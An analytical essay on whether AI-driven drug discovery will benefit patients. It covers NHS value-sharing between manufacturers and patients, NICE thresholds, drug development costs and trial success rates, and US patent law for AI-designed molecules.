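At the lower threshold, the manufacturer gets all of the value for ten years and patients get all of it afterwards. After discounting, the first ten years account for 30% of the total. At the higher threshold, the health service pays twice as much for the same health, so the manufacturer's share doubles to 60%. Patients as a group are worse off while the patent lasts, and later gains don't make up for the loss until year 26. At a threshold above £50,000, they never do, and the manufacturer's share exceeds 100% because the payments displace more health than the drug will ever add.

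The York economists then applied the method to 12 real NICE decisions, using the prices the NHS paid after any confidential discounts. Four inexpensive drugs gave patients most of the value. The makers' share was 9% for nalmefene, a treatment for alcohol dependence that cost only £1,110 per QALY, and 6% for the heart drug rivaroxaban. The share exceeded 100% in seven of the 12 cases and reached 260% for pembrolizumab when used for lung cancer. At the same threshold, biological drugs gave patients less of the value than small molecules did, because biosimilars arrive more slowly and cost more than generics.

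Across all 12, manufacturers got 51% of the value and patients 49%. One decision, on the prostate cancer drug enzalutamide, accounts for more than half of the manufacturers' total. A different sample could easily have given a different average, so the wide spread between drugs is better evidence.

The gap between these figures and the earlier range of 2% to 41% comes largely from how the two methods treat money. Suppose people would pay £60,000 for a year of full health but the NHS can produce one for £15,000. If £15,000 moves from a hospital to a drug company, patients lose health worth £60,000 and the company gains £15,000, a net loss of £45,000. When Woods and colleagues valued health at £60,000 and counted payments to makers as money, the makers' share fell to between 1% and 65%. The patients' share did not change, and patients still lost out overall in the same seven cases.

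The method best suits a health service with a fixed budget. An American insurer can raise its premiums to pay for a new drug, and its customers may then give up holidays or wages instead of operations. Irene Papanicolas, who worked on a later study of the NHS, said in LSE's *More health lost than gained from NHS spending on new medicines* (2024) that paying high prices for drugs can do more harm where budgets are tight than where they are flexible.

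### Twenty years of new drugs in England

In that later study, *Population-health impact of new drugs recommended by the National Institute for Health* (Lancet, 2024), Naci, Murphy and colleagues examined 183 drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020, and used sales data to estimate how many people took each one. About 19.8 million patients gained 3.75 million QALYs, and the drugs cost the NHS an extra £75.1 billion. At £15,000 per QALY, the same money could have bought 5 million QALYs from existing services, so the country had a net loss of about 1.25 million.

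The results varied a lot by disease. Cancer drugs produced a net loss of 0.87 million QALYs, while drugs for infections and eye diseases produced net gains. Naci and colleagues calculated that a typical drug would have improved the population's health only if its extra cost had been 42% lower.

These numbers mostly cover drugs under patent. Only 35 of the 183 had a generic or biosimilar rival by 2020, and NICE made more than half of the decisions after 2014. Cheap copies of many of these drugs will benefit patients for decades after the study period. Allowing for price cuts where copies already existed made little difference to the result, but that is weak evidence about the effect of copies still to come. The work by Woods and colleagues is a better guide to the long run because it includes the years after the patent, although it covers far fewer drugs.

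Both studies suggest a problem for the abundance claim. On average, the drugs in the Lancet study displaced 1.33 QALYs for each one they added. If AI doubled the number of useful new drugs and the NHS paid for them on the same terms from a fixed budget, the health loss during the patent years would also double. Patients who got the new drugs would benefit, as would everyone who eventually used the cheap copies, but people waiting for other kinds of care in the meantime would be worse off.

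### The dispute over £15,000

Everything in the Lancet result depends on the cost of a displaced QALY. Dividing the £75.1 billion by other figures shows how much.

| Cost of one displaced QALY | QALYs displaced | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| £12,936 | 5.8 million | −2.1 million |
| £15,000 | 5.0 million | −1.25 million |
| £20,000 | 3.75 million | about zero |
| £30,000 | 2.5 million | +1.25 million |

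The drug industry rejects the £15,000 figure. In *Is investing in medicines harming the health of the UK population?*, Jordan set out the case for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, the manufacturers' trade body. She traced the figure to a 2015 estimate of £12,936, which researchers based on incomplete death records and adjusted for quality of life. She cited later work showing that other plausible assumptions could put the figure within NICE's range of £20,000 to £30,000. If the true figure is in that range, the loss would disappear.

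Her other arguments are weaker. She wrote that £15,000 would be £19,085 in current prices, but the NHS spent the £75.1 billion between 2000 and 2020, when prices were lower. She also contrasted £15,000 with the £70,000 at which the Treasury values a QALY. The Treasury figure is what a year of full health is worth to people, while £15,000 is what it costs the NHS to produce one. The gap could mean that the NHS needs more money, but it doesn't show that the money would be best spent on drugs.

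Jordan also pointed to the £6.5 billion in rebates that drug companies paid the government from 2019 to 2023. Naci and colleagues did not count rebates. Subtracting all of this would cut the estimate of displaced care to about 4.6 million QALYs, still well above the 3.75 million gained. Most of those payments also fall outside the years of the study.

Her strongest point may be that the NHS rarely closes a service to pay for a drug. Nobody can name the patients who lost the 5 million QALYs. Naci acknowledged this, saying that the team had estimated a total effect without linking it to specific care (Euronews, 2024). But drug spending can displace care and reduce health without closing a service, for example when a hospital hires fewer nurses than it planned or lets a waiting list grow. Economists estimate this effect from how death rates vary with local health spending, so the result is an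 uncertain statistical estimate for the whole health service.

The dispute became more urgent after Britain and the United States made a trade deal in December 2025. From April 2026, NICE's normal range rose to between £25,000 and £35,000. In the invented example from York, moving from £30,000 to £35,000 would raise the manufacturer's share from 60% to 70% without adding any health. Cross, Claxton and Hill, in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*, estimated in July that the deal as a whole would cost the English NHS an extra £44.7 billion by 2036 and cause about 229,000 deaths by displacing other care.

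That estimate applies unless the government provides more money to cover the cost (BMJ Group, 2026). A government spokesperson disputed earlier calculations of this kind and called the deal a vital investment (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026). A critical appraisal, *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, objects that the figure includes the deal's costs but leaves out its benefits. Manufacturers have begun to publish estimates of those benefits, including one from November described in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026). Cross and colleagues expect few new treatments, since NICE already approved more than 90% of the drugs it assessed and thinks the higher threshold may add only two to five a year. Those few drugs could still reach 15,000 patients a year, so both sides may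 be right about access and still disagree about what it costs.

The three critical studies are not independent confirmations. Claxton also worked on the 2021 York study and Woods on the Lancet study, and all three start from closely related research on what NHS spending achieves.

### What share should manufacturers get?

A health service that paid only the cost of production would give companies no reason to develop new drugs. If it paid the full value of every drug, patients as a group would gain nothing from any of them. The York economists have since looked for the split between these extremes that would give patients the most health over time.

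The split that is best for patients depends on how strongly drug development responds to revenue. A model from the US Congressional Budget Office implies that 1% more revenue worldwide leads to about 0.45% more new drugs. Suppose that drugs now under patent will provide 100 units of health, and that future drugs will provide another 230 if manufacturers keep getting half of the value. Patients then receive half of 330, or 165. At that rate of response, patients gain the most if the manufacturers' share falls to 22%. Future drugs then provide only 159 units, but patients keep 78% of the total of 259, or 202.

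Other estimates of the response run from 0.23% to 1.5%, and the best share from 13% to 51%. The best share could be as low as 6% if higher payments mainly attract weaker drugs, as one study of cancer medicines suggests. The York economists put it at roughly 20%, assuming that all countries follow the same policy or that Britain cares as much about future patients abroad as about its own. If Britain considered only its own patients, the best share would be much lower. The percentage applies only to value from private research, so manufacturers should get less of the total where public laboratories did part of the work.

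Cheaper research can make it worth raising the manufacturers' share slightly. Suppose the whole cost of developing a drug halves, and companies respond as they would if payments had doubled. A health service could then halve the manufacturers' share from 22% to 11% and still get as many new drugs as before, and patients would receive 230 units of health instead of 202. Raising the share to 24% would give patients even more, about 248 units, because each pound paid to manufacturers would lead to more new drugs than it did before.

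That calculation assumes that companies will respond to money as strongly as they do now. If trial places are scarce, as in the earlier hospital example, higher payments may mostly raise the price of those places. If the response were 0.23% instead of 0.45%, the best share at today's research costs would fall from 22% to 13%. If cheap design let many small companies start projects they could also afford to test, the response could be stronger and the best share higher.

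Under NICE's threshold, a company that used AI to halve its research costs could still charge the NHS up to £35,000 per QALY, so none of the savings would automatically reach the NHS.

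## Development costs and the clinical record of AI-designed drugs

How much drug companies could save through AI depends on what they now spend on the work that AI makes cheaper.

### The cost of one approved drug

The best-known estimate of drug development costs comes from *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016), which surveyed ten multinational companies about 106 drugs first tested in people between 1995 and 2007. It put the average cost of an approved drug at $2.56 billion in 2013 dollars. Companies spent $1.4 billion of that directly, and the rest is the cost of tying up money for years.

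Most of the $1.4 billion went on drugs that failed. Taking one drug through all three phases of human trials cost about $339 million, including $255 million for Phase 3. But only 12% of the drugs that entered trials won approval. For each success, companies had to start eight or nine drugs in Phase 1, then take five of them into Phase 2 and about two into Phase 3. Together those trials cost $965 million, and the work before human trials added $430 million.

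Economists add to a drug's cost the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited, a step called capitalisation. DiMasi and colleagues used a rate of 10.5% a year above inflation. On their timeline, a company spends the average preclinical dollar more than nine years before approval, and by then it has grown to about $2.55. The $430 million of preclinical spending therefore counts as $1.1 billion. Trials happen closer to approval, so their $965 million grows only to $1.46 billion.

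If everything before human trials became free and other costs stayed the same, the cost of a drug would fall by 43%. Free design alone would save less, because the $1.1 billion preclinical cost also covers making the compounds and testing them in cells and animals. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reports that AI was cutting preclinical costs and timelines by as much as 70%, based on a survey of 80 industry insiders by the investment bank TD Cowen. Cutting all preclinical costs by 70% would reduce the total by about 30%, but the 70% figure describes the best cases.

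Slow trials account for part of the $1.1 billion. DiMasi and colleagues found that eight years passed between a drug's first human trial and its approval. If that fell to four years, the same $430 million of laboratory spending would grow to only about $730 million.

### Was discovery ever expensive?

Santoro writes that designing the molecule "was never the expensive part". How well the evidence supports him depends on whether failed projects and the cost of capital are counted. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US health department, estimates that a single successful drug costs $173 million excluding failures, with 7% spent on work before human trials. Companies pay for many preclinical projects for every drug that reaches the market, and including the failures raises the preclinical share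 to 27% of $516 million. Adding the cost of capital raises it to 40% of $879 million.

The 40% doesn't independently confirm DiMasi's 43%, because Sertkaya and colleagues had contract data on the cost of trials but not of laboratory work, so they used DiMasi's ratio between the two. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* cites an older estimate that put discovery and preclinical work at a third of cash spending. Simoens and Huys (2021) reviewed the literature in *R&D Costs of New Medicines* and found only a few studies that broke down the total. In those studies, clinical development made up 50% to 58% of it.

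Trials cost more than discovery, but discovery is also expensive. Its cost matters even more to small companies, which often sell their drug after Phase 2 and never pay for a Phase 3 trial. *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an investor's essay in The Century of Biology, used the health department's cost figures to show that preclinical work makes up about 30% of spending through Phase 2, even without counting failures.

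Other researchers have reached lower totals. *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine* (Wouters, McKee and Luyten, 2020) used companies' financial filings and put the median at roughly $1 billion. At RAND, a research institute, Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues studied 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (2025) reports their results, a median of $708 million and a mean of $1.31 billion, which fell to $950 million when they left out just two drugs. If DiMasi's 43% preclinical share held for the median drug in the RAND study, free preclinical work would save about $300 million instead of $1.1 billion.

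Neither study helps much in checking the 43%. Filings often leave out what a drug's previous owner spent on discovering it, and the RAND team spread each company's whole research budget over the months patients spent in its trials.

All of these figures also leave out public money. According to *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals*, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, spent an average of $2.96 billion for each new drug approved from 2010 to 2019, assuming the same 10.5% cost of capital. Many drugs can draw on the same basic research, so each new drug does not require this much additional spending. But the figure suggests that working out which protein to target has been very expensive, and that taxpayers have paid for much of it.

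In the earlier entry example, free design brought in a third seller only if it removed at least 37.5% of the cost of entry. DiMasi's 43% is above that threshold, but costs would fall by the full 43% only if all the work before trials, including animal testing, became free.

### Success rates by phase

AI could also save money by designing drugs that fail less often. The most widely quoted count of trial results for AI-discovered drugs comes from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues for Boston Consulting Group. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed Phase 1 by the end of 2023 were successful. The historical Phase 1 success rate is 40% to 65%. Of the smaller number of molecules that had completed Phase 2, about 40% succeeded.

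With 21 successes out of 24, the true Phase 1 success rate could plausibly be from about 69% to 96%. The gap is probably too large to be luck alone, but the choice of drugs might explain it. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* includes critics' argument that most AI projects work on well-understood biology, with chemistry that is less likely to cause safety problems. A drug aimed at a protein that other medicines already block safely should do well in Phase 1 whether or not AI designed it. A fair comparison would match each AI molecule with conventional ones for similar targets and diseases.

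Another problem is that companies call a drug AI-discovered whether AI ran the whole search or helped with only one step, as *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes. Many of the outcomes in the count also came from company announcements, and companies have less reason to publicise failures than successes.

A drug has to pass every stage, so its chance of approval is the product of the success rates at each stage. The first row below uses typical historical rates, and each of the other rows changes one or two of them.

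| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Regulator's review | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical rates | 52% | 29% | 58% | 91% | 8% |
| Better Phase 1 | 85% | 29% | 58% | 91% | 13% |
| Better Phases 1 and 2 | 85% | 40% | 58% | 91% | 18% |

The first result matches the 7.9% in *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*. The increase from 13% to 18% may not be due to AI. Boston Consulting Group treats 40% as the ordinary Phase 2 success rate, and DiMasi's sample implies about 35%. AI-designed drugs have done little or no better than either rate. Santoro reports that the consultants expect AI to roughly double the overall odds of success, from 5–10% to 9–18%, with all the gain coming in Phase 1.

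The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* reports that Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis, has said better safety predictions could raise the success rate from 8% to 16%. But even if every drug passed Phase 1, historical success rates in the later stages would bring the overall rate to only 15%. To reach 16%, AI would also have to prevent failures in the larger, later trials, where some drugs do fail for safety reasons.

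Later reviews have reached broadly similar conclusions. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* describes progress through trials as similar to that of conventional drugs. But molecules that had finished Phase 2 by 2023 were designed with software from several years earlier, so the 40% figure is weak evidence about what current models can do.

### The leading drugs

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug design, offers a distinction that helps interpret these results. Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. One of the review's cases is MRTX1133, a conventionally designed drug against a common cancer mutation. Its developer ended the Phase 1 trial, reportedly because drug levels in patients' bodies varied too much, and moved on to other molecules for the same target. Better design might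 prevent failures like this one, but it can't make a drug effective if it targets the wrong protein.

Insilico Medicine used AI both to pick the target of its drug rentosertib, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. The Phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 21 sites in China and divided them among three dosing schedules and a placebo. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest daily dose could force out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could force out 20 millilitres less. The result is promising, but each group had only about 18 patients and the trial was mainly meant to check safety.

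Insilico announced in September 2026 that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial. The company plans to enrol 320 people, according to IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug companies. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is further ahead. Its owner, Takeda, reported in December 2025 that the drug had outperformed both a placebo and an existing pill in two Phase 3 trials. Whether it counts as AI-designed is debatable, because its developers relied heavily on software that simulates the physics of how a molecule binds, with machine learning in a supporting role. A drug for the same target, TYK2, was already on the market, so the biological risk was much lower than for rentosertib. By a broad definition, an AI-designed drug has already succeeded in Phase 3. Santoro must be using a narrower definition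 when he writes that the first are only now reaching that point.

The FDA does not classify drugs by whether AI helped design them, so there is no official list of approved AI-designed drugs. Axios reported in July 2026 that the agency had not yet approved an AI-discovered drug.

The definition matters for the failures too. In 2025 Recursion, one of the best-known AI drug companies, dropped its leading drug, REC-994, for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain. Early signs that it worked did not last. The molecule already existed, and Recursion's system had picked out a new use for it by analysing images of cells. The failure was therefore in AI's choice of a use, although critics often cite it as a failure of AI design.

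Several other drugs have also failed or stalled:

- BenevolentAI's BEN-2293 missed its efficacy goals in 2023.
- Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and it never got past an early trial, as Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reported.
- Schrödinger halted a leukaemia drug, SGR-2921, in 2025 after two deaths related to the treatment.
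- Exscientia's DSP-1181, the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, proved safe in Phase 1, but its developers dropped it anyway.

The first two cases fit the pattern of good molecules and doubtful biology. The deaths in Schrödinger's trial do not, and they show that computational design hasn't removed the basic safety risk.

### Which improvement would save most?

Each row changes one success rate, cost or timeline in DiMasi's cost figures and keeps the rest fixed, which gives a rough ranking of their effects.

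| Change | Cost per approved drug | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.56 billion | |
| All work before human trials is free | $1.46 billion | 43% |
| 71% of drugs pass Phase 2 instead of 35% | $1.56 billion | 39% |
| Every phase of trials costs half as much | $1.83 billion | 29% |
| Trials and review take half as long | $1.92 billion | 25% |
| 85% of drugs pass Phase 1 instead of 60% | $2.10 billion | 18% |

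Only the 18% saving in the last row has support from the clinical record of AI-designed drugs. Combined with a 70% cut in preclinical costs, it would lower the total by 39%, to about $1.6 billion. That would be a large gain for the industry, but the total would still be far above the tens of millions Hassabis hopes for. Even if preclinical work were free and every drug succeeded, one pass through the three clinical phases would cost $339 million in cash on DiMasi's figures, or about $117 million on Sertkaya and colleagues' lower figures.

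### Eroom's law

Drugs did not become cheaper to develop when discovery tools became much cheaper in the past. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell about a hundredfold, halving roughly every nine years. This happened even though DNA sequencing, automated screening and computer-aided drug design improved enormously. Analysts call the trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law spelled backwards, because computer chips improved rapidly over the same period.

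The OECD's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* gives two main explanations for the decline. One is that old drugs remain effective after their patents expire, when their prices often fall to around a tenth of the branded price, so a new drug has to be better than something both good and cheap. Generics now make up more than 90% of American prescriptions. This competition pushes companies towards diseases that earlier research failed to treat.

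Tests in animals with bacterial infections or high blood pressure predicted human results well, so researchers found good drugs for those conditions and had little further use for the tests. The diseases that still lack good drugs, such as advanced Alzheimer's, are often ones where a drug can cure mice without helping people.

A better laboratory test can be worth more than a larger number of candidates. Suppose one candidate in 50 would work in patients, and a test passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. About 16% of the drugs that go on to human trials will work. If AI supplies ten times as many candidates of the same quality, ten times as many go on to trials, but still about 16% of them work. If a better test passes only 5% of the bad ones, the success rate rises to about 27%.

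Yearly drug approvals have roughly doubled since 2010. The OECD essay attributes part of the increase to genetics, which helps researchers match a drug to patients whose disease has a known genetic cause. Many of these diseases are rare, so the typical new drug now has fewer eligible patients. The Century of Biology reports that drugs whose targets have genetic support are two to three times as likely to succeed, which shows that better information about targets can raise success rates in patients.

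The main disagreement is over whether AI can do the same for common diseases. The OECD essay predicted only a modest effect in the near term, because the data on poorly treated diseases are too sparse and unreliable to train a good model. The essay predates the current generation of models, but its argument is about data, and better models don't automatically produce new measurements of diseased human tissue.

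### Cheaper and faster trials

Regeneron's co-founder George Yancopoulos has said that a trial cost about $10,000 per patient when the company began in 1988 and can now cost $500,000, according to The Century of Biology. The $500,000 figure is an extreme case. Sertkaya and colleagues found that Phase 3 trials cost an average of about $53,000 per patient. A typical trial has 630 patients, so it costs roughly $33 million, and companies usually run more than one.

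Mulcahy and colleagues found that a 1% increase in patient-months of trials was associated with 0.92% more research spending. This is only a correlation, but it supports Amodei's argument that drugs with larger effects would be much cheaper to develop because their trials need fewer patients.

Regulators can also ask for less evidence. In February 2026 the FDA's leaders said that one large trial with supporting evidence would normally be enough for approval, instead of the traditional two. Halving Phase 3 spending would save about 11% of DiMasi's total. The actual saving will be smaller, because many cancer and rare-disease drugs already win approval on a single trial. The Trump administration is also pushing to reduce animal testing, and Axios expects much of that work to move to computer models and laboratory-grown human tissue. That would let AI reduce more of the $1.1 billion preclinical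 cost.

Some companies run their early trials abroad. In Australia, an ethics committee can clear most early trials without a full review by the national regulator. China has introduced a 30-working-day review for some trial applications, and Axios reports that the country's lower labour costs and quick turnaround are attracting billions in investment. But Phase 1 accounts for only about 16% of DiMasi's total, so halving its cost would save about 8% of the total. Companies probably benefit more from learning sooner which drugs to abandon.

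Companies also use AI in the trials themselves. Bristol Myers Squibb aims to cut development times by 30% with AI, and its chief executive said the company was well on its way to beating that target, according to MedCity News (2026). Narasimhan thinks new models could shorten development from twelve years to seven or eight. Anthropic markets Claude for drafting trial protocols and says Novo Nordisk uses it for clinical documents. These are targets and sales material, not measured savings. On DiMasi's figures, finishing a month earlier would save about $21 million in capital costs per approved drug and give the company an extra month of sales under patent. Faster paperwork could plausibly save a few months, but it wouldn't shorten the time that patients must spend taking the drug.

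### Who controls the scarce step

Good evidence that a drug works in patients is still scarcer than good molecules. Ben Liu, who runs the drug developer Formation Bio, says he offered a promising university drug to a large company and was told, "We already have more good drugs discovered than we can afford to prosecute." TD Cowen's survey suggests that the number of development programmes could grow by more than 10% in three to five years. If budgets for large trials don't grow too, more sellers of drug candidates will compete for the same few buyers.

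Small companies now submit about two-thirds of Phase 1 trials, and most plan to sell to a larger company that can pay for Phase 3. This arrangement favours the large company as long as late trials stay expensive. The Century of Biology argues that much cheaper trials would let more small companies bring their own drugs to market, as Regeneron did. Trial reform could therefore do more than cheap design to change who keeps the profit.

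Knowledge about targets is also scarce, but hard to charge for. A company can patent a molecule, but if it spends years developing a better laboratory model of a disease and uses it to find the right target, the first successful human trial reveals that target to every rival. The OECD essay concludes that companies invest too much in new chemistry and too little in better disease models. Companies also learn from rivals' disappointing results. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Exscientia stopped work on one of its cancer drugs after a competitor's data suggested that the approach had limited effect. If AI makes rival molecules easy to design, competitors could follow a successful trial faster, adding to the business stealing described earlier.

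Anthropic is starting its own programmes on diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, and The Decoder reports that it will focus on the preclinical stage. AI could make that stage cheap enough to give away. But Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that the human trials behind one new drug for an infection cost about $136 million once failures are included. A government or charity would probably have to pay for those trials.

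## Patents on AI-designed molecules

A company that pays for human trials needs to keep copies off the market until it has recovered its costs. For most drugs the main protection is a patent on the molecule itself. According to Rai's *The Reliability Response to Patent Law's AI Challenges*, drug companies decide whether to start trials largely based on how strong that patent looks and how long it will last.

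Cheap AI design complicates several requirements for a US patent on a molecule, each in a different way. The application must name the people who invented the molecule and show other chemists how to make and use it. The molecule must be new, and it must not be obvious to an ordinary chemist in the field. The applicant must also give some use for it, but the standard is low and doesn't require animal tests.

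### Who invented the molecule?

In 2019 Stephen Thaler applied for two US patents that named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. The Patent Office refused. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, upheld the refusal because the patent statute calls inventors "individuals", which the court took to mean human beings. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

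Drug companies name people as inventors, so their patents depend on whether those people did enough to qualify. American law requires "conception", meaning that someone had a definite idea of the complete invention, clear enough for a person of ordinary skill to make it. Under Patent Office guidance from February 2024, a person had to have made a "significant" contribution. Just giving a problem to an AI system might not be enough, but improving the system's molecule in the laboratory could be.

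Building the AI could also make someone an inventor. *Navigating the USPTO’s AI inventorship guidance in AI-driven drug discovery* describes one of the USPTO's examples, in which an engineer who trained a general model was not an inventor of the resulting drug, but an engineer who built a new model to remove a particular flaw from earlier compounds was. This rule could have been valuable to AI companies, because by default a co-inventor also co-owns the patent and can license it independently.

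The Office replaced the guidance in November 2025, and the ordinary rules of conception now apply whether or not the inventors used AI. Sterne Kessler's *AI Is Inventing Molecules* explains that the Office now treats AI as a sophisticated laboratory tool, which can never be a joint inventor. A patent granted on this basis could still fail in court, since judges don't have to accept the Office's reading of the law. If a court found that a machine had conceived the molecule, there might be no inventor to name and no valid patent, whereas when people disagree about who invented something, as they did over the gene-editing tool CRISPR, somebody ends up owning the patent.

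Sterne Kessler's *When AI drives discovery* (2026) describes a hypothetical generic manufacturer using this argument to challenge the patent on an approved drug. Steptoe's *An AI-Designed Drug Enters Phase III* discusses how the argument might apply to rentosertib, Insilico's lung drug. The company's patents name only people as inventors, but its scientists have described in an article how one AI system identified the target and another designed molecules for it. Rai draws the opposite conclusion from the same article, because it also explains what people contributed to each model and how they combined the models.

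Sequeira and Tsang argue in *Some AI-Discovered Drugs Carry More IP Risks Than Others* that the danger is greater when a compound is easy and predictable to make. For example, a laboratory can often make a short protein by routine methods once it has the sequence, so a human inventor has less to add.

A patent on an AI-designed molecule would still be hard to overturn, because American courts presume that a granted patent is valid and require clear and convincing evidence that it isn't. Many of the warnings come from law firms that sell patent advice. Goodwin's *AI Drug Discovery Tests the Limits of Patent Law* (2025), for example, says that unclear rights threaten the returns on AI-designed drugs.

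### When AI makes a molecule obvious

Examiners and judges decide whether a molecule was obvious by imagining a chemist of ordinary skill who knows the earlier literature. If that chemist would have tried the molecule with a reasonable expectation of success, nobody can patent it. As chemists come to rely on AI, examiners and judges may have to assume that the imagined chemist uses it too.

Suppose anyone can ask a public model for molecules that block a known target, and eight of its first ten suggestions usually work. A company would struggle to argue that one of those ten was a surprise. It would have a much better case if only one suggestion in a thousand worked, because a chemist would have had little reason to expect any given suggestion to succeed.

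Rai thinks obviousness will not be a critical problem until general-purpose models can give scientifically reliable answers to general questions. Until then, she expects most serious drug research to depend partly on private data and skills, which the imagined chemist used to judge obviousness does not have. General models have improved a great deal since she wrote this in 2025, so her argument now applies better to a large drug company with decades of unpublished results than to a start-up that relies on a model anyone can use.

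Using AI does not itself make a molecule obvious, because the patent statute says that how an invention was made cannot count against it. *Insilico Medicine* (2025), a post on the patent-law blog IPKat, suggests that AI might help an applicant. When a new molecule resembles known ones, the inventors have to show that it is better in some way, and an AI system might find an unexpected benefit. AI firms may need such arguments as often as other companies do, because Freilich and Rai's *Using Patents to Assess the Novelty of AI-Generated Drugs* reports a preliminary finding that the average AI-generated drug is no more novel than drugs from conventional research.

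### Machine-generated lists

A patent applicant has to give some use for a molecule, but an earlier publication can block the patent without mentioning any use. An old list that includes a compound's structure can defeat a later patent on that compound, even if nobody ever made the compound. A company may still be able to patent a new use or a formulation, though generic makers often find such patents easier to get around.

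AI makes it very cheap to produce these lists, whether by accident or to stop rivals from getting patents. Random lists would do little damage. Rai cites estimates of 10³³ to 10⁶⁰ drug-like molecules, so a list of a trillion would cover at most one in 10²¹. A list of 100,000 structures that a good model predicts will act on a particular protein could do much more harm, because the best drug for that protein might well be among them. This kind of blocking will become more effective as models improve.

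In 2024 the Patent Office asked for comments on whether AI-generated material that no human has reviewed should carry the same weight as other publications. Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports three researchers' prediction that AI will lead examiners to grant more patents that explain too little, and to reject more good applications because of earlier AI-generated text that never really disclosed the invention.

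Rai proposes that a publication should count against a patent only if it gives a specific, scientifically plausible use for the molecule. That rule would keep random lists of molecules from blocking patents, but it might not stop targeted lists, since a model that picks molecules for a particular protein can easily add a plausible use.

### How much can one patent cover?

*Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023) concerned antibodies that lower cholesterol by blocking a protein called PCSK9. Amgen had sequenced 26 such antibodies, but its patents claimed every antibody that bound to certain sites on the protein and blocked it. There was evidence that millions more could fit this description. The Supreme Court unanimously held the claims invalid because Amgen had given other scientists little more than "research assignments" for finding the rest.

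The decision makes it hard for one company to patent all the drugs that act on a target by describing what they do. Rivals can look for a different molecule with the same effect, and AI should help them find it sooner. Patent applications normally become public 18 months after filing, often before the drug has entered trials. Quinn (2026), in *AI and Drug Patents*, uses the term "super-fast followers" for competitors that could analyse a published invention and quickly apply for patents on related candidates. Followers that could afford trials would add to the business stealing described earlier.

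Broad claims are still possible where the applicant can teach others to predict which molecules will work. A very reliable AI model might meet that standard, but the molecules it finds may be too obvious to patent if the model is public. If the model is private, the company may have to reveal enough for others to get the same results without the model, giving away much of its advantage.

*Amgen* also does little to restrict narrow claims to particular structures. A company that cannot claim everything that blocks a protein can still apply for patents on hundreds of individual molecules that might block it.

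### What AI firms have patented

The best evidence on the patents AI firms file comes from *What Patents on AI-Derived Drugs Reveal*, a 2025 study in Science by the American law professors Janet Freilich and Arti Rai. They began with 116 "AI-native" firms, companies that present themselves as relying on AI to find their drugs, according to Duke Law School's *AI is flooding the zone with patents* (2025). These firms held 77 granted patents on compounds. Freilich and Rai matched each one with a randomly chosen patent on a small-molecule drug from a company that was not an AI firm. The two patents had to be filed by the same law firm, for companies in the same size class, and no more than two years apart.

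IPKat's *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?* (2025) gives the main results:

| | AI-native firms | Matched firms |
|---|---|---|
| Patents that report any tests in live animals | 23% | 47% |
| Average number of compounds tested in animals, per patent | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Patents that report how the body handles the drug, or its toxicity | 12% | 26% |
| Patents that describe a specific formulation | 1% | 14% |

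With 77 patents in each group, a gap as wide as the one in the first row would rarely arise by chance, but its true size could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 40 percentage points.

Freilich and Rai worry that AI firms are patenting molecules before doing enough work on them. Other companies may then avoid those molecules, and the AI firms may not find a partner willing to pay for trials. IPKat replies that patent law has never required animal tests, and that fewer than half of the matched patents included any. A company interested in licensing a drug will also ask for data that isn't in the patent. Leaving a dose or formulation out of the patent can even be good strategy, because the company can patent it separately later.

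These are good reasons not to treat the patents as a full record of the testing. IPKat is less convincing when it argues that AI firms have little to gain from patenting molecules they don't expect to sell, because it also says that small biotechnology companies file early to attract investors. A patent that helps a start-up raise money is useful to it even if the drug never reaches a trial.

The sample can't isolate the effect of AI, because some of the matched companies probably used it too and patents seldom reveal its use. When Rai examined 135 patents on drugs and other outputs from 40 AI-native firms, only four mentioned AI. The *Science* study also covers patents filed before large language models became common, so it is weak evidence about current practice. "Patents on AI-Derived Drugs" (Freilich and Rai, *Nature Biotechnology*, 2026) is more positive about the science, describing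 evidence of scientific progress in these patents alongside new legal problems.

### Two opposite fears

Some fear that a few firms will use AI to file early patent applications on large numbers of molecules and then charge anyone who wants to develop them. A similar rush began in the 1990s, when new sequencing machines led to many patent applications on gene fragments whose purpose nobody knew. In 1999 the Patent Office announced that it would reject such applications unless they gave a specific and substantial use, and the Federal Circuit later approved this policy. Rai wants a comparable standard for all inventions. Applicants could meet it with laboratory tests or by explaining how they had checked their AI.

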